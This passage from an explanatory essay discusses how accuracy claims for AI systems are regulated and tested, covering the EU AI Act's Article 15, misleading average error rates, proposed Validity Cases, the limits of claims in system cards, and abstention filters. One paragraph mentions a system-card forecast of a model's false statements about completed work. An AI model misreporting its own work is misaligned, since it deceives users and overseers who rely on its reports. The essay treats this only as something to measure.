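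The Act sets no minimum accuracy score. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that no standard, guideline or court ruling yet explains what "appropriate" accuracy means. They describe a skin-cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. If two people in every 1,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate, despite missing every case. The Act uses "accuracy" broadly to mean how well a system does the job it was designed for, so a provider has to justify its choice of metric and report accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall.

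Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standard to describe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers, most of whom may assess their own compliance. Two companies could then declare figures that nobody can compare. Customers and regulators would still have a declared figure to check.

The Act also sets no expiry date for a declared figure, but it requires systems to perform consistently, so a test before sale can't be enough on its own. A checklist in *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a system that alerts people when performance drops.

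### Averages offered as guarantees

An accurate average error rate can still mislead someone who relies on it. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a single hallucination rate counts invented citations, wrong doses and outdated guidelines together. Suppose a model answers 10,000 medical questions, 100 of them about doses, and gets 30 of the dose questions and 70 of the others wrong. Its overall error rate is 1%, but a patient who asks about a dose has a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer.

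They also object that the questions people might type into a language model have no natural probability distribution for a test sample to represent. This overstates the problem for a developer that already has millions of users. When OpenAI replayed recent conversations with its new models, its forecasts of misbehavior rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so last month's questions do help predict next month's. The objection is much stronger for a product with no users yet, or for a hospital that adopts a general chatbot for work that hardly appears in the developer's records.

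Mukundan and colleagues propose replacing a bare average with a *Validity Case*. Whoever wants to rely on a system states what it is supposed to establish, for which people, in what setting and over what period. They also list the changes that would require new evidence, such as a new model or a new group of patients, and name someone who can suspend the system's use. The developer supplies evidence of what the model can do, but the hospital has to show that the evidence applies to its own patients. Filling in the form could easily become routine, and Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether a Validity Case improves decisions.

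### The claims in system cards

OpenAI's 2026 system cards make narrower claims than most advertising. For example, the claim that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol covers only conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. It doesn't show how often Astra is wrong in an average week, and it may not hold for events after the test if one model's knowledge is more recent than the other's.

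The card for GPT-5.6 contains predictions that OpenAI can check within weeks, such as the one about false statements about completed work. For the test to be fair, OpenAI has to decide before release which weeks it will measure, how large an error would count as a failure, and what happens if it changes the grader or the model's instructions in the meantime. Changes to the simulation prevented a fair check of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5.

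Developers should not carry either kind of claim over to a new version without testing it again. "Fewer errors than Sol" applies only to one version of Astra with particular tools. OpenAI needs to repeat the comparison if it connects Astra to a different search engine.

### Would this standard block useful releases?

Requirements like these can delay better models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the AI Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and argues that this year's amendment mainly provided more time. The criticism applies to some extent even to ordinary chatbots. Suppose a company's current model gets 12% of answers wrong, its new one gets 8% wrong, and users ask ten million questions a day. Holding back the new model for eight weeks to collect more evidence would mean about 22 million extra wrong answers.

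But limiting claims doesn't have to delay a release. The company can release the better model at once, publish the dated score it has and leave out any promise about next year. Similarly, the Workado order restricts what that company may say about its detectors but doesn't stop it from selling them.

Article 15 goes further because it will require high-risk systems to be accurate enough before they reach the market. Mukundan and colleagues would also make valid evidence a condition of approval. To address the worry that this would block releases, they propose approving only the uses that the evidence supports. For example, a hospital might let a model draft messages for a clinician to review but not let it advise patients alone. They would also allow controlled trials to collect the missing evidence.

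A developer can also support a narrower claim by having the model abstain from some questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A filter then withholds 150 answers that look outdated, of which 60 are wrong and 90 are right. Of the 850 answers that remain, 810 are right, or about 95%. Losing 90 correct answers is reasonable if the questions are about drug doses, but probably not if they are about film trivia.

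Users may never see a warning that appears only in a system card, and Mukundan and colleagues argue that restrictions must be built into the product's interface and the staff's procedures. Monitoring finds errors only after people have received them. That is tolerable when someone can correct the mistake, but a voter who misses a registration deadline because of a chatbot's error can't register afterwards. For questions like this, a developer should re-test early enough to fix the answers or switch them off before the deadline.
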